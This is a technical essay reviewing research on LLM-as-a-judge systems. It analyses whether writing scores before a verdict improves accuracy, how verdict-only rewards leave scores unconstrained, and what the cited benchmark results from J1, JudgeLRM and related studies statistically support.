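A judge that always chooses the answer with the higher score has the same accuracy as its scores, so the verdict is redundant except as a tiebreaker. This judge will still beat a verdict-only judge if scoring leads to better decisions than choosing directly, but a scores-only judge would get the same benefit.

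The verdict adds something of its own only when it breaks a tie or overrides the scores. Each override either corrects a mistake or introduces one. If the judge overrides its scores on a share c of pairs, and a share r of those overrides are right, accuracy changes by

c · r − c · (1 − r) = c · (2r − 1)

Suppose the higher-scored answer is the better one in 72 of 100 pairs, and the judge's verdict overrides the scores in 10 of them. If seven of the overrides are right, accuracy rises to 76 percent. If only four are right, it falls to 70 percent. Overrides are most likely to help when the scores are close, because a small lead may come from rounding or noise. Overriding scores of 9.5 and 2.0 would usually be a mistake, unless the judge had mixed up the answers when it wrote the scores.

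Extra material in the context could make a language model's verdict worse, because real models are not guaranteed to be able to ignore it. In theory it should never do harm, because a judge can disregard it. Xu and colleagues' definition requires that every predictor be able to ignore what it receives.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed eight judges a text with a "prior score" that was really a random number below the pass mark of 4 out of 5. Seven of the eight gave lower scores than they did without it. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The prompt also described the text as a revision, so the prior score may not account for the whole drop. In a classification task, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76 to 68 percent. Its accuracy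 still fell when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis.

These scores and labels came from outside, and a judge's own scores should be better than random. But the experiment shows that a number can influence a judgment without being informative, so a bad pair of scores might make the wrong verdict more likely.

### Editing the scores

The decisive test of whether the verdict depends on the scores is to swap a written 8 and 6 and see whether the verdict moves towards B. Two other edits to the same scores are also informative:

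- **6 and 4.** The gap is the same, so the verdict should not change. If it does, the judge is responding to the level of the scores or to the disruption.
- **7 and 7.** The verdict now has to come from the rest of the context, which shows what the judge would choose without a lead in the scores.

The probabilities of the two verdicts reveal more than the verdict itself, since editing the scores might lower the probability of A from 99 to 60 percent without changing the choice. If the chain of thought already concludes that A is better, the edited scores contradict it, and a judge that still picks A may just be giving more weight to the longer text, so the test is cleaner when the reasoning does not name a winner.

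If the verdict follows edits to the scores, it depends on them, but the judge may not use them well. To test this, the researcher could replace the scores with those from an unrelated pair and measure accuracy. A small drop would mean the scores contribute little. If accuracy fell below that of the same judge without scores, the judge would be relying on scores it should ignore.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on other kinds of intermediate output. Twelve models filled in a rubric, a checklist, a query or a record of a program's steps, then gave a final answer that was supposed to follow from it by a fixed rule. The researchers edited the intermediate output so that the rule gave a different answer. In a fact-checking task, the models' answers matched their own checklists 72 percent of the time on average, but matched the checklist both before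 and after the edit only 49 percent of the time.

The models relied on the intermediate output more when they needed it. In a chemistry grading task, where the grade is a sum over rubric items, Llama 3.1 70B's agreement fell only from 70 to 64 percent when Somov and colleagues also counted the edits. In a task that required predicting a program's output, the largest model's agreement fell from 74 to 16 percent, probably because it could work out the answer from the code and ignore the altered record. A judge that sees both answers can likewise reach a verdict without its scores. Edits that introduced an error also changed the final answer more reliably than edits that corrected one, which suggests that inaccurate scores might hurt a verdict more than accurate scores help it.

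Part of the problem was that the rule was hard to apply. When the models passed their intermediate output to an external tool that computed the answer, the gap between agreement before the edit and agreement both before and after it nearly disappeared in most cases. Comparing two scores is much easier than adding up a rubric, so this difficulty should affect a judge less. The scores-only format works like the external tool because a program picks the higher score. This guarantees that the scores decide the outcome, but the judge can't use the context to break ties or correct errors.

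### What a reward on the verdict teaches

A reward on the verdict alone does not determine what the scores mean. Take any trained judge and make two changes. Wherever it would write a score s, it now writes 10 − s, and when it chooses a winner it treats low scores as good. If p describes the original judge and p′ the altered one, then p′(s) = p(10 − s) and p′(y | s) = p(y | 10 − s), where s stands for the pair of scores. The probability of each verdict is unchanged:

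Σ_s p′(s) · p′(y | s) = Σ_s p(s) · p(y | s)

The two judges earn the same reward, although one writes high scores for good answers and the other writes low ones. The same argument works for any relabeling that keeps different pairs of scores distinct. The reward constrains the scores even less when the judge ignores them. In the following examples, A is the better answer in both pairs, and the judge always chooses it.

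| How the judge scores | Clear difference | Small difference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| By quality | 9.5 and 2.0 | 7.5 and 7.0 | 1 |
| On a reversed scale | 0.5 and 8.0 | 2.5 and 3.0 | 1 |
| 9 for the answer it has already chosen, 8 for the other | 9.0 and 8.0 | 9.0 and 8.0 | 1 |
| The same for every answer | 5.0 and 5.0 | 5.0 and 5.0 | 1 |

The judge that picks A first and then writes 9 and 8 to match is the hardest to detect, because its scores always agree with its verdicts. Those scores reflect only the earlier decision and don't measure how much better A is. Agreement between scores and verdicts is therefore weak evidence that the scores helped. Somov and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B to follow edited intermediate outputs. In the fact-checking task, its agreement with its own checklists rose from 72 to 93 percent, but the share of cases in which it also followed the edits stayed at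 about 30 percent.

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of training gives every token in a judgment the same credit. Suppose a judge gives A a 6 and B an 8, then correctly chooses A. Training makes the misleading scores more likely along with the correct verdict. Over many examples these cases should cancel out, provided that misleading scores lead to wrong verdicts more often than right ones. Training can therefore improve the scores directly only if the verdict depends on them. It can also improve them indirectly, by improving the reasoning that comes before the scores and the verdict.

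A judge starts from a model pretrained on many ratings out of ten, the J1 prompt states that a higher score means a better answer, and the reward doesn't favor a reversed scale. Whitehouse and colleagues also slightly penalized their 8B judge for drifting from the original model, though they dropped the penalty for the 70B judge. These influences make it likely that higher scores will continue to mean better answers. They do less to preserve the size of the gaps between scores, because a judge can gradually settle on scores of 9 and 8 without changing what a high score means.

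Rewarding the scores themselves would constrain them more. In the scores-only format, the judge earns its reward by giving the better answer the higher score, so it can't use a reversed scale. But scores of 9 and 8 still earn the same reward as 9 and 1. A pointwise judge has less freedom because it scores each answer separately, so it needs a standard that works across many comparisons. Researchers would need labels for how much better one answer is to determine how large the gap between scores should be.

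Hong and colleagues show that feedback on the steps before the verdict can make a judge more accurate. They gave a copy of the judge a human annotator's reasons for preferring one answer, then trained the original to match the copy's word probabilities throughout the judgment. On subjective categories, these judges were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate than judges trained on verdicts alone. The feedback concerned the reasoning, especially the choice of criteria, so it is unclear whether feedback on scores would help as much.

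### When scores should help

Scores should help most when a judge would otherwise give its verdict immediately, particularly if the judge is weak and the answers differ in several ways. The judge needs to use a scale fine enough to separate close answers and give similar scores whenever it reaches the same assessment. It should choose the higher-scoring answer when the gap is wide and reread the answers when the gap is small. If the scores are not already informative, training needs to either reward them directly or start from a judge whose verdicts depend on them.

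A judge that has already compared the answers in a long chain of thought has much less to gain from writing scores first, and a careless score can still mislead it. Whitehouse and colleagues' judges reason this way, and in the scores-then-verdict format their scores were not rewarded separately. By this argument, adding scores should have made little difference to their accuracy.

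## Judges trained to give a verdict, scores, or both

Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct three times with the same data and algorithm, to give only a verdict, only scores, or scores and then a verdict. The scores-then-verdict judge came last on all five benchmarks, mostly by small margins. But results on some of these benchmarks can vary just as much when the format stays the same, so the experiment provides little evidence that the scores did harm and none that they helped.

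### Data, prompts and rewards

The training set has 22,000 pairs of answers, and no person labeled them. About 17,000 pairs start from a real user's request in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. A language model produces the worse answer by altering the request and answering the altered version. If the user asked for a poem about autumn, the worse answer might be a competent poem about winter. The other 5,000 pairs come from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and the worse answer reaches a wrong result. The labels therefore record which answer is better but not by how much.

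Each pair appears in both orders in the same training batch, so favoring a position doesn't increase a judge's reward. The three prompts begin with the same instructions but differ in the output they specify at the end and in what earns the reward.

| Format | What the judge writes at the end | When it earns a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | A or B | The verdict matches the label |
| Scores-only | A score from 0 to 10 for each answer | The better answer has the higher score |
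| Scores-then-verdict | Both scores, then A or B | The verdict matches the label, whatever the scores |

Every other judgment earns 0.

The training algorithm, which compares each judgment's reward with the average of its group, is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Its standard form also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

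When three of five verdicts are right, the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right verdict has an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.22. Dividing by the standard deviation helps to show how much the results vary from one training run to the next.

### Results on five benchmarks

The table gives each judge's percent accuracy before and after training. The JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval figures are lower because they use position-consistent accuracy.

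| Benchmark | Before training | Verdict-only | Scores-only | Scores-then-verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 55.6 | 59.8 | 60.2 | 59.5 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 42.0 | 41.7 | 41.4 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 71.5 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 41.0 |
| Mean of the five | 48.3 | 61.8 | 61.3 | 59.7 |

The means in the last row differ from the "Overall" figures that Whitehouse and colleagues print beside this comparison (63.9, 63.4 and 61.7). Those figures are about two points too high for all three judges, so the mistake doesn't affect the ranking. Elsewhere the paper gives 61.9 for the same verdict-only judge.

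Training mattered far more than format, raising the verdict-only judge's mean by 13.5 points, while the best and worst formats are 2.1 points apart. On JudgeBench, the three judges got 147, 146 and 145 of the 350 pairs right. About two thirds of the 2.1-point gap comes from FollowBenchEval, so much of the case against writing scores first depends on that one benchmark.

### How much of the difference could be chance?

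FollowBenchEval has only 205 pairs. The verdict-only judge got 99 of them right and the scores-then-verdict judge got 84, a difference of 15 pairs or 7.3 percentage points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.483 × 0.517 / 205 + 0.410 × 0.590 / 205) = 0.049

or 4.9 points. The drop is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally accurate judges would differ by at least this much, in one direction or the other, about 14 percent of the time.

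The results are not really independent, because both judges saw the same 205 pairs and started from the same model. A paired test would take this into account. McNemar's test, the usual choice, ignores the pairs on which both judges were right or both were wrong. If only the verdict-only judge was right on b pairs, and only the scores-then-verdict judge was right on c pairs, the test statistic is

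z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The published accuracies give b − c, which is 15, but not b + c. If b was 25 and c was 10, z would be 2.5, which is fairly strong evidence of a real difference between the two judges. If b was 58 and c was 43, z would be 1.5. The result passes the conventional 5 percent threshold only if b + c is 57 or less. Calculating b + c requires each judge's result on each pair.

The other benchmarks have more pairs but smaller differences. On PPE, the scores-then-verdict judge is 0.3 points behind the verdict-only judge, with a standard error of about 0.5. On RewardBench, it is 0.6 points behind, with a standard error of about 1. The 1.9-point gap on RM-Bench would be 1.9 standard errors if the roughly 4,000 samples were independent. But RM-Bench presents each answer in three styles, so many samples share a question. If the effective sample size were a third as large, the gap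 would be 1.1 standard errors. The two judges' means across all five benchmarks differ by 2.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.3.

Even a clear result on a paired test would apply only to these two trained judges. Training also involves chance, because the model learns from judgments it samples at random. To compare the formats themselves, researchers would need to train several judges in each format and check whether judges differ more between formats than within the same format.

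Whitehouse and colleagues report no repeated training runs. They ran two of their larger judges with eight random seeds each, and accuracy on PPE Correctness, the part of PPE with automatically checked answers, varied by only about 0.1 points. These seeds changed only how the finished models judged, so the 0.1 points don't include variation between training runs.

An earlier version of the paper includes an experiment that is close to a repeated run. It trained a verdict-only judge with a negative reward for a wrong verdict, where the default judge received 0. In standard GRPO, this should make no difference. If the negative reward is −1, three right verdicts and two wrong ones have an average reward of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.98, so the advantages are again +0.82 and −1.22. If the implementation was standard and every judgment received one of the two rewards, the two judges differed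 only by chance.

Their results still differ from each other about as much as results differ between formats. The table compares them with the scores-then-verdict judge and with four other verdict-only judges from the same work, each with one change to its training.

| Judge | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only, default training | 42.0 | 73.4 | 48.3 |
| Negative reward for wrong verdicts | 44.9 | 70.8 | 42.0 |
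| Reward for correct formatting | 40.3 | 71.8 | 49.3 |
| Prompt that asks for a plan first | 44.3 | 71.8 | 50.2 |
| No penalty for drifting from the original model | 42.9 | 69.8 | 48.3 |
| Bonus for more varied output | 39.4 | 71.7 | 42.4 |
| Scores-then-verdict | 41.4 | 71.5 | 41.0 |

The judge trained with the negative reward scored 6.3 points below the default judge on FollowBenchEval, almost as large a drop as the 7.3 points for scores-then-verdict. On RM-Bench its drop was larger, 2.6 points compared with 1.9. The default judge also has the highest RM-Bench result of the six verdict-only judges, so almost any alternative would look worse beside it. The other five average 71.2, slightly below the scores-then-verdict judge. Some of the changes, particularly the bonus for varied output, may have made training worse, so the spread in the table is only a rough guide to how much results vary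 by chance.

The PPE results are steadier. All six verdict-only judges score between 59.0 and 59.8, and the test has almost 23,000 samples. Accounting for sampling error alone, the 95 percent interval for the effect of adding scores runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.6. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least for an 8B judge trained this way.

### What the comparison leaves open

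Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that predicting the verdict alone performs as well as the other formats, and their results support this. They also suggest that scores can show how strongly the judge prefers one answer and help to rank more than two answers. This is plausible but needs its own evidence, because when a judge sees two answers, the score it gives one may depend on the other. The same answer might get an 8 next to a poor rival and a 6 next to an excellent one, and a ranking that mixed the two scores would be unreliable.

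The format comparison covers only the 8B model. A stronger model might write more accurate scores, or it might already compare answers so well that the scores add nothing. In all three formats, the judge also writes a long comparison first. It may name a winner there before giving any scores, so the experiment can't show whether scores would help a judge that had to answer immediately.

The paper does not report how often the scores-then-verdict judge chose the answer it had scored higher. We therefore can't tell from the accuracy figures whether its verdicts ever disagreed with its scores, or whether those disagreements improved accuracy.

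The format comparison also doesn't report how often each judge's verdict flips when the answers swap places. FollowBenchEval counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, so the scores-then-verdict judge could have lost 15 pairs because it judged the answers less accurately or because its verdict flipped more often. Whitehouse and colleagues show elsewhere how much flips can matter. When they rewarded a verdict-only judge only if it was right in both orders, its position-consistent accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 39.1 to 43.9 percent, while its accuracy in each order stayed the same or fell slightly.

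### Wider gaps when the judge sees both answers

The scores-only judge can be compared with a pointwise judge that Whitehouse and colleagues trained on the same pairs. This judge scores the two answers in separate runs, and both runs receive a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score, so training needs no labels for individual answers.

On PPE Correctness, the 8B scores-only judge used fewer distinct scores than the pointwise judge and put a larger gap between the scores of the better and worse answers. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute this to training, where a judge that sees both answers can contrast them directly, while a pointwise judge must learn fine distinctions from one answer at a time.

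In the measurement model, a judge's accuracy depends on the size of the gap relative to its noise, so a wider gap doesn't necessarily make the judge more accurate. If contrast doubles both the gap and the noise, accuracy stays the same.

Wider gaps do help when the judge rounds its scores. In the example with an average gap of 0.5 points, rounding to whole points produced ties in 44 percent of runs and lowered accuracy from 79 to 72 percent. Doubling the gap and its noise would cut ties to 23 percent of runs and raise accuracy to 77 percent. A judge that exaggerates differences can thus lose less information to rounding, even though its unrounded scores contain no more information about the answers.

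The pointwise judge's narrower gaps did not make it clearly worse. The 8B version gave the better answer the higher score on 53.8 percent of PPE Correctness pairs and tied on 9.4 percent. With half credit for ties, its accuracy is 58.5 percent, compared with the verdict-only judge's average of 58.8 percent over the two orders. The pointwise judge looks much better on position-consistent accuracy, at 53.8 percent compared with 39.1, because it sees one answer at a time, so its scores can't change when the answers swap places.

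A wide gap between two responses' scores does not establish that the scores measure the degree of preference. Larger gaps would also have to go with higher accuracy or, on pairs that people voted on, with larger majorities. The training labels don't help, because they are the same for a slight advantage and an overwhelming one.

### Why the best J1 judge writes scores

The most accurate judge in the J1 family uses scores. Whitehouse and colleagues trained this judge, a version of Qwen3 32B, jointly on scores-only pairwise judging and pointwise judging, and they call it a multitask judge. A pointwise judge sees only one answer, so it has to write a score. If the pairwise task also ends in scores, the model can learn one kind of output for both. This is a likely reason they chose scores-only pairwise judging, though they don't state it explicitly.

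On PPE Correctness, the multitask judge is right on 76.8 percent of pairs when it sees both answers. A verdict-only judge built from the same model is right on 74.6 percent. The difference is about four standard errors, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain it. But the multitask judge writes scores instead of a verdict, and it was also trained to judge answers pointwise. Separating the effects of these two differences would require a 32B scores-only judge without the pointwise training. At 8B, where that comparison exists, the scores-only judge gets 59.7 percent on PPE Correctness and the verdict-only judge gets 59.2, a difference of less than one standard error.

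There is some evidence that the combined training caused the pairwise improvement. When both 32B models score answers separately, the multitask judge gets 70.6 percent of pairs right and ties on 10.5 percent, while a judge trained only on pointwise scoring gets 69.3 percent right and ties on 13.0 percent. Both write scores, so a switch from verdicts to scores can't explain this improvement. But it is smaller than the pairwise one and again comes from a single training run. None of these 32B judges writes scores and then a verdict, so the multitask result isn't direct evidence on whether scores improve a later verdict.

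### Rewarding the size of the scores

J1's scores-only reward checks only which score is higher. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a reward that also depends on the scores' values. Their judge reads two answers, reasons about them and writes a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each, with no separate verdict. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GRPO on 100,000 pairs that GPT-4 had already scored.

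The reward has four parts:

r = r_format + r_relation + r_absolute + r_confidence

Let s_1 and s_2 be the judge's scores and s_1* and s_2* be GPT-4's.

- r_format is 1 for correctly formatted output. It is −0.5 if a score is off the scale and −1 for severe formatting errors.
- r_relation is 2 if the judge's scores imply the same winner, or the same tie, as GPT-4's, and −1.5 otherwise.
- r_absolute is 1 if both scores match GPT-4's exactly. It is 0.6 if the outcome is right and the total error, |s_1 − s_1*| + |s_2 − s_2*|, is at most 2. Otherwise it is 0.
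- r_confidence is 0.2 if the outcome is right and the judge's gap is at least as wide as GPT-4's, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose GPT-4 gave the two answers 9 and 6. A correctly formatted judgment would earn the following rewards.

| Judge's scores | Relation | Absolute | Confidence | Total, with 1 for format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 and 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 and 7 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
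| 9 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 7 and 7 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

J1's scores-only reward would be the same for the first four rows. This reward distinguishes between them, so a judge that writes 9 and 8 for every pair loses reward. It slightly favors exaggerated gaps, since 10 and 5 gets a higher reward than 8 and 7, although both have a total error of 2. The judge also learns to imitate GPT-4's scores, so its scores measure real quality only as well as GPT-4's do.

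Chen and colleagues trained a second 7B judge without the absolute and confidence rewards and tested both judges on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 pairs that people had labeled as a win, a loss or a tie. The judge trained with the full reward agreed with 78.3 percent of the labels, and the second judge agreed with 75.8 percent. The difference is about 1.3 standard errors if the results are independent. The gap in F1 was wider, with 75.1 for the full reward and 70.4 for the reduced one. F1 combines precision and recall, and here it appears to give the rare ties as much weight as wins and losses.

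Most of the effect on F1 disappears when ties are left out. On the remaining pairs, roughly 90 percent of the total, F1 was 83.5 with the full reward and 82.4 without the rewards for score size. Those rewards may therefore have taught the judge when to call a tie more than which answer was better. F1 was also unstable. When Chen and colleagues added a small reward for longer reasoning, F1 dropped to 71.3 while agreement stayed at 78.3 percent.

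Both judges in this ablation write scores, so it tests how to reward scores but not whether a judge should write them. A comparison with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example judgments, is even harder to interpret because the two judges differ in their training and, at least in one example, in whether they reason before scoring. The fine-tuned 7B judge had an F1 of 68.0, seven points below the judge trained with GRPO. In the example, a request for study notes on US history, the fine-tuned judge gave both answers a 5 and then explained the scores. The GRPO judge first worked through the errors and repetition in one answer and then gave scores of 2 and 9, in line with all three human annotators.

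DeepSeek-GRM, a judge also trained with a reward on its scores, writes a critique and then a score for each answer. With two or more answers, the reward is 1 if the best answer has the highest score, with no tie for first place, and −1 otherwise. For a pair, this is equivalent to J1's scores-only reward under standard GRPO, because replacing 0 with −1 does not change the advantages. For a single answer, the reward is 1 if the score matches a known label and −1 otherwise, which ties the score to a fixed scale.

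Whitehouse and colleagues list DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on PPE Correctness as 59.8 percent, compared with 74.6 percent for their verdict-only 32B judge. The two models differ in base model, size and training data, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of scores. DeepSeek-BTRM is a closer comparison for DeepSeek-GRM, since it also has 27 billion parameters and is listed with the same number of training pairs, 237,000. It outputs a single number without writing any text, and reaches 66.7 percent.

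The result is the opposite on J1's data. Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to score responses without writing any reasoning, using the Bradley–Terry formula to turn differences between scores into probabilities of preference. This model comes closest in this work to estimating latent quality directly, but it averaged 66.6 percent on the five benchmarks, compared with 69.2 percent for the J1 judge that reasoned and then wrote only a verdict. Both averages are higher than those in the format comparison, apparently because they count accuracy with the responses shown in only one order on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval.

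### Feedback on the reasoning, and judging several answers

One way to address the weakness of a verdict-only reward is to reward the scores directly. Hong and colleagues instead use self-distillation, in which the judge learns from a copy of itself that has read a human annotator's reasons, so it gets a correction for every token.

The corrections were concentrated where the judge chose its criteria. In 102 judgments, the words that named or defined criteria made up 16.7 percent of the tokens but accounted for 44.4 percent of the total difference between the judge and its copy. In a story-writing task, for example, the judge assigned an 83 percent probability to naming originality as its next criterion. The annotator had stressed verifiable facts, and the copy spread its probability over alternatives including correctness and fidelity.

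Hong and colleagues found that it was better to ignore many of the corrections. They measured how much the annotator's reasons reduced the model's uncertainty about the next token:

ΔH = H(judge) − H(copy)

Here H is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. In each judgment, the method discards the 70 percent of positions with the highest ΔH, where the copy tends to be more certain than the judge. Hong and colleagues suspect that learning from those positions makes the judge memorize particular phrases.

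A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 80.3 percent over RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 after training on verdicts alone, 80.2 percent with all the corrections and 82.5 percent with the selected ones. Training on verdicts alone still did better on the mathematics questions in RewardBench 2, at 87.4 percent compared with 84.2. The main criterion for those questions is obvious, and the judge mostly needs to apply it carefully.

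These judges wrote no scores, but the method could in principle correct scores. A copy of the judge given the reason people preferred A would likely put more probability on a high score for A. Its prediction would probably also be more certain than the judge's, and the selection rule would then often discard the correction. Researchers would have to change the rule, or exempt scores from it, to find out whether such feedback makes scores more informative.

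*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with J1, moves from judging pairs to judging larger groups of answers. It presents RLLM, which Whitehouse and colleagues describe as the follow-up to J1. RLLM first trains a judge on tasks with known answers. The judge then compares several answers from another model at once, and its judgments become that model's rewards.

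Whitehouse and colleagues expected scores to be useful for this kind of task, since the assistant's training needs a reward for every answer in the group. Aggarwal and colleagues found that RLLM worked better than training with silent reward models or rule-based answer checkers. The judge was also more useful when it was trained on answers from the model it would later assess. Judges without that training did worse, including the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers only prompted. These comparisons concern the source of the judge's training data and the choice of reward model, so they add no evidence to the 8B experiment on how written scores affect a verdict.

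## Judges that are prompted, not trained, to score before choosing

Most LLM judges get no special training. A developer prompts a general-purpose model and reads the reply, so comparing two output formats takes only two prompts. Both prompts go to the same model, which avoids the random variation between training runs that makes Whitehouse and colleagues' comparison harder to interpret. However, the wording of the prompts matters more.

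### Scoring both answers or choosing one

In March 2025, Wang and colleagues compared scoring with choosing in four judges: GPT-4o, two small general models (Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) and Prometheus 2 7B, a small model built for evaluation. In the scores-only format, the judges gave scores from 1 to 9. Each judge was tested with and without a short chain of thought and saw every pair in both orders. The accuracy figures (in percent) use the probability-weighted average of a judge's possible replies instead of its single most likely reply.

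| Judge and benchmark | Scores-only | Verdict-only | Scores-only, with chain of thought | Verdict-only, with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 87.6 | 90.5 | 87.1 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 76.8 | 68.6 | 72.1 | 74.2 |
| Mistral 7B, RewardBench | 71.0 | 59.1 | 68.1 | 63.9 |
| Prometheus 2 7B, RewardBench | 70.8 | 48.8 | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 86.8 | 85.9 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
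| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 81.2 | 76.5 | 82.3 | 80.0 |
| Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | 80.4 | 65.5 | 80.0 | 73.5 |
| Prometheus 2 7B, MT-Bench | 80.9 | 33.4 | 78.3 | 75.4 |

Without a chain of thought, the three small judges were 8 to 22 points more accurate on RewardBench when they gave scores than when they chose directly. A chain of thought narrowed the gap, and Llama then did slightly better on RewardBench by choosing directly. GPT-4o was 2.9 points more accurate on RewardBench when it chose directly. On MT-Bench, its two formats were about a point apart, which is within the sampling error. All four models are now several generations old, so the figures mainly show how weak and strong judges differed at the time.

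The suggestion that scoring can replace reasoning applies mainly to weak judges, because Wang and colleagues think that comparing two answers at once requires a capable judge. The best evidence for it is that all three small judges were more accurate on both benchmarks when they scored without a chain of thought than when they chose with one. Mistral, for example, got 71.0 percent of RewardBench right when it scored immediately and 63.9 percent when it explained its reasoning before choosing.

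However, the intermediate step is only one number. The judge writes a score for the first answer, and Wang and colleagues then read the probability of each possible score for the second. If the first answer gets a 7 and the second has an expected score of 7.4, the second wins. The second score is in effect a comparison with the first. Writing one number adds little computation, so much of the gain may come from asking an easier question.

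Some of the difference between scoring and choosing may also come from notation. The verdict-only prompt asks for a symbol, ">" if the first answer is better and "<" if the second is. Prometheus was right on only 33.4 percent of MT-Bench pairs in this format, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Position bias can't explain this, because it largely cancels when each pair is shown in both orders. A judge that had some idea which answer was better but mixed up the symbols could do this badly. Notation can't be the whole explanation, since Llama and Mistral used the same symbols correctly on most of RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs. They struggled with mathematics and code, where Mistral got 50.6 percent right by choosing and 80.2 percent by scoring.

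About three quarters of the accuracy GPT-4o lost by scoring was on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs, where it was 70.8 percent accurate when it gave scores and 79.4 percent when it gave a verdict. In some of those pairs, a plain answer follows the instruction and a polished one doesn't.

None of these judges wrote a verdict after its scores, so the results don't show whether scoring first would help a weak judge choose better.

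### What a chain of thought does to scores

A chain of thought usually made the scores less accurate. Removing it helped in 30 of 40 comparisons, which covered scoring answers one at a time and both together. But a chain of thought improved the verdicts of all three small judges on both benchmarks, and it hurt only GPT-4o's verdicts on RewardBench.

Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to a narrower score distribution. When GPT-4o rated single answers from RewardBench on the nine-point scale, the average standard deviation of that distribution was about 0.8 points without a chain of thought and 0.3 points with one. Once the judge has written an explanation, the distribution depends on that one line of reasoning and no longer reflects the judge's initial uncertainty.

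A standard result about variance makes the idea precise. If s is the score and t is the chain of thought, then

Var(s) = E[Var(s | t)] + Var(E[s | t])

The first term is the average variance of the scores after a given chain of thought. The second is the variance between the mean scores of different chains of thought, which a judge that writes only one misses. Suppose half of the chains of thought a judge might write dwell on a minor flaw in an answer and lead to scores around 5, while the other half pass over it and lead to scores around 8. If the standard deviation within each half is 0.5, the total variance is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5, which gives a standard deviation of 1.6. After any single chain of thought, the standard deviation is only 0.5. If a slightly worse answer always scores 6, the better answer wins with an average of 6.5 over all chains of thought, but a judge that writes only one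 gets the pair wrong about half the time.

A judge that scores immediately may retain some of the uncertainty across possible explanations in its wider score distribution, but it doesn't literally average over explanations it never wrote. Scoring immediately mostly helps people who read the score probabilities. When Wang and colleagues had judges score RewardBench answers one at a time, removing the chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points using the probability-weighted average score, but by only 1.4 points using the most likely score, so a developer who reads only the written score loses little accuracy by asking for an explanation.

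Uncertainty that no longer shows in the score can show up as disagreement between runs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge the same 500 pairs of answers to hard coding and mathematics prompts several times, with a setting meant to remove randomness. The outcome (a win for either side or a tie) changed from one run to the next on 21.2 percent of pairs when the judge reasoned first, compared with 5.6 percent when it wrote only a verdict.

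The two prompts also disagreed on 41.6 percent of pairs. Without reasoning, the share of ties rose from 18.5 to 43.5 percent. Yorke counts a pair as tied if its verdicts in the two orders average to zero, so some of these ties may be opposite verdicts that canceled. The missing reasoning may not account for the whole change, because the verdict-only prompt also left out instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors. The pairs had no labels giving the correct verdicts, so the more repeatable prompt was not necessarily more accurate.

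### Judges that reason at length

The case for reasoning looks much stronger in the work of Jayarao and colleagues. They asked three small Qwen 3 models for verdicts on RewardBench pairs, showing each pair in both orders and using the same prompts with the models' thinking mode on and off. Averaged over the four categories, thinking raised accuracy from 51.9 to 62.0 percent for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, from 67.6 to 77.9 percent for the 1.7B model, and from 79.1 to 89.7 percent for the 4B model.

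For the 4B model, thinking used about 1.8 times as much computation as judging without thinking. Combining several ordinary judgments used three times as much and gained less than a point. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt used eight times as much and gained 4.5 points. The improvement therefore depended on how the extra computation was used.

Part of the conflict with Wang and colleagues is only apparent, because the harm they report is mostly to scores, while Jayarao and colleagues asked for verdicts. On verdicts, Wang and colleagues also found that small judges choose better after a chain of thought.

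The two studies also tested different kinds of reasoning. Wang and colleagues asked for a short explanation, using one unoptimized prompt per format. Qwen 3's developers trained it to work through problems at length in its thinking mode. On the mathematics and code pairs, thinking raised Qwen 3 4B's accuracy from 77.1 to 96.1 percent, while GPT-4o was right 93.6 percent of the time without an explanation and 93.0 percent with one. GPT-4o had less room to improve, but the short explanation didn't raise its accuracy at all.

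Whether reasoning helps also depends on the kind of question. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) describes three patterns from a set of cases: reasoning helps when a judge has to check something, such as the steps of a proof, adds little when the better answer is obvious, and does harm when it brings in irrelevant considerations. The results for Qwen 3 4B fit the first two. Its thinking and non-thinking modes were both right on 93.4 percent of ordinary chat pairs. On the difficult chat pairs, the thinking mode alone was right on 22.5 percent and the non-thinking mode alone on 4.0 percent.

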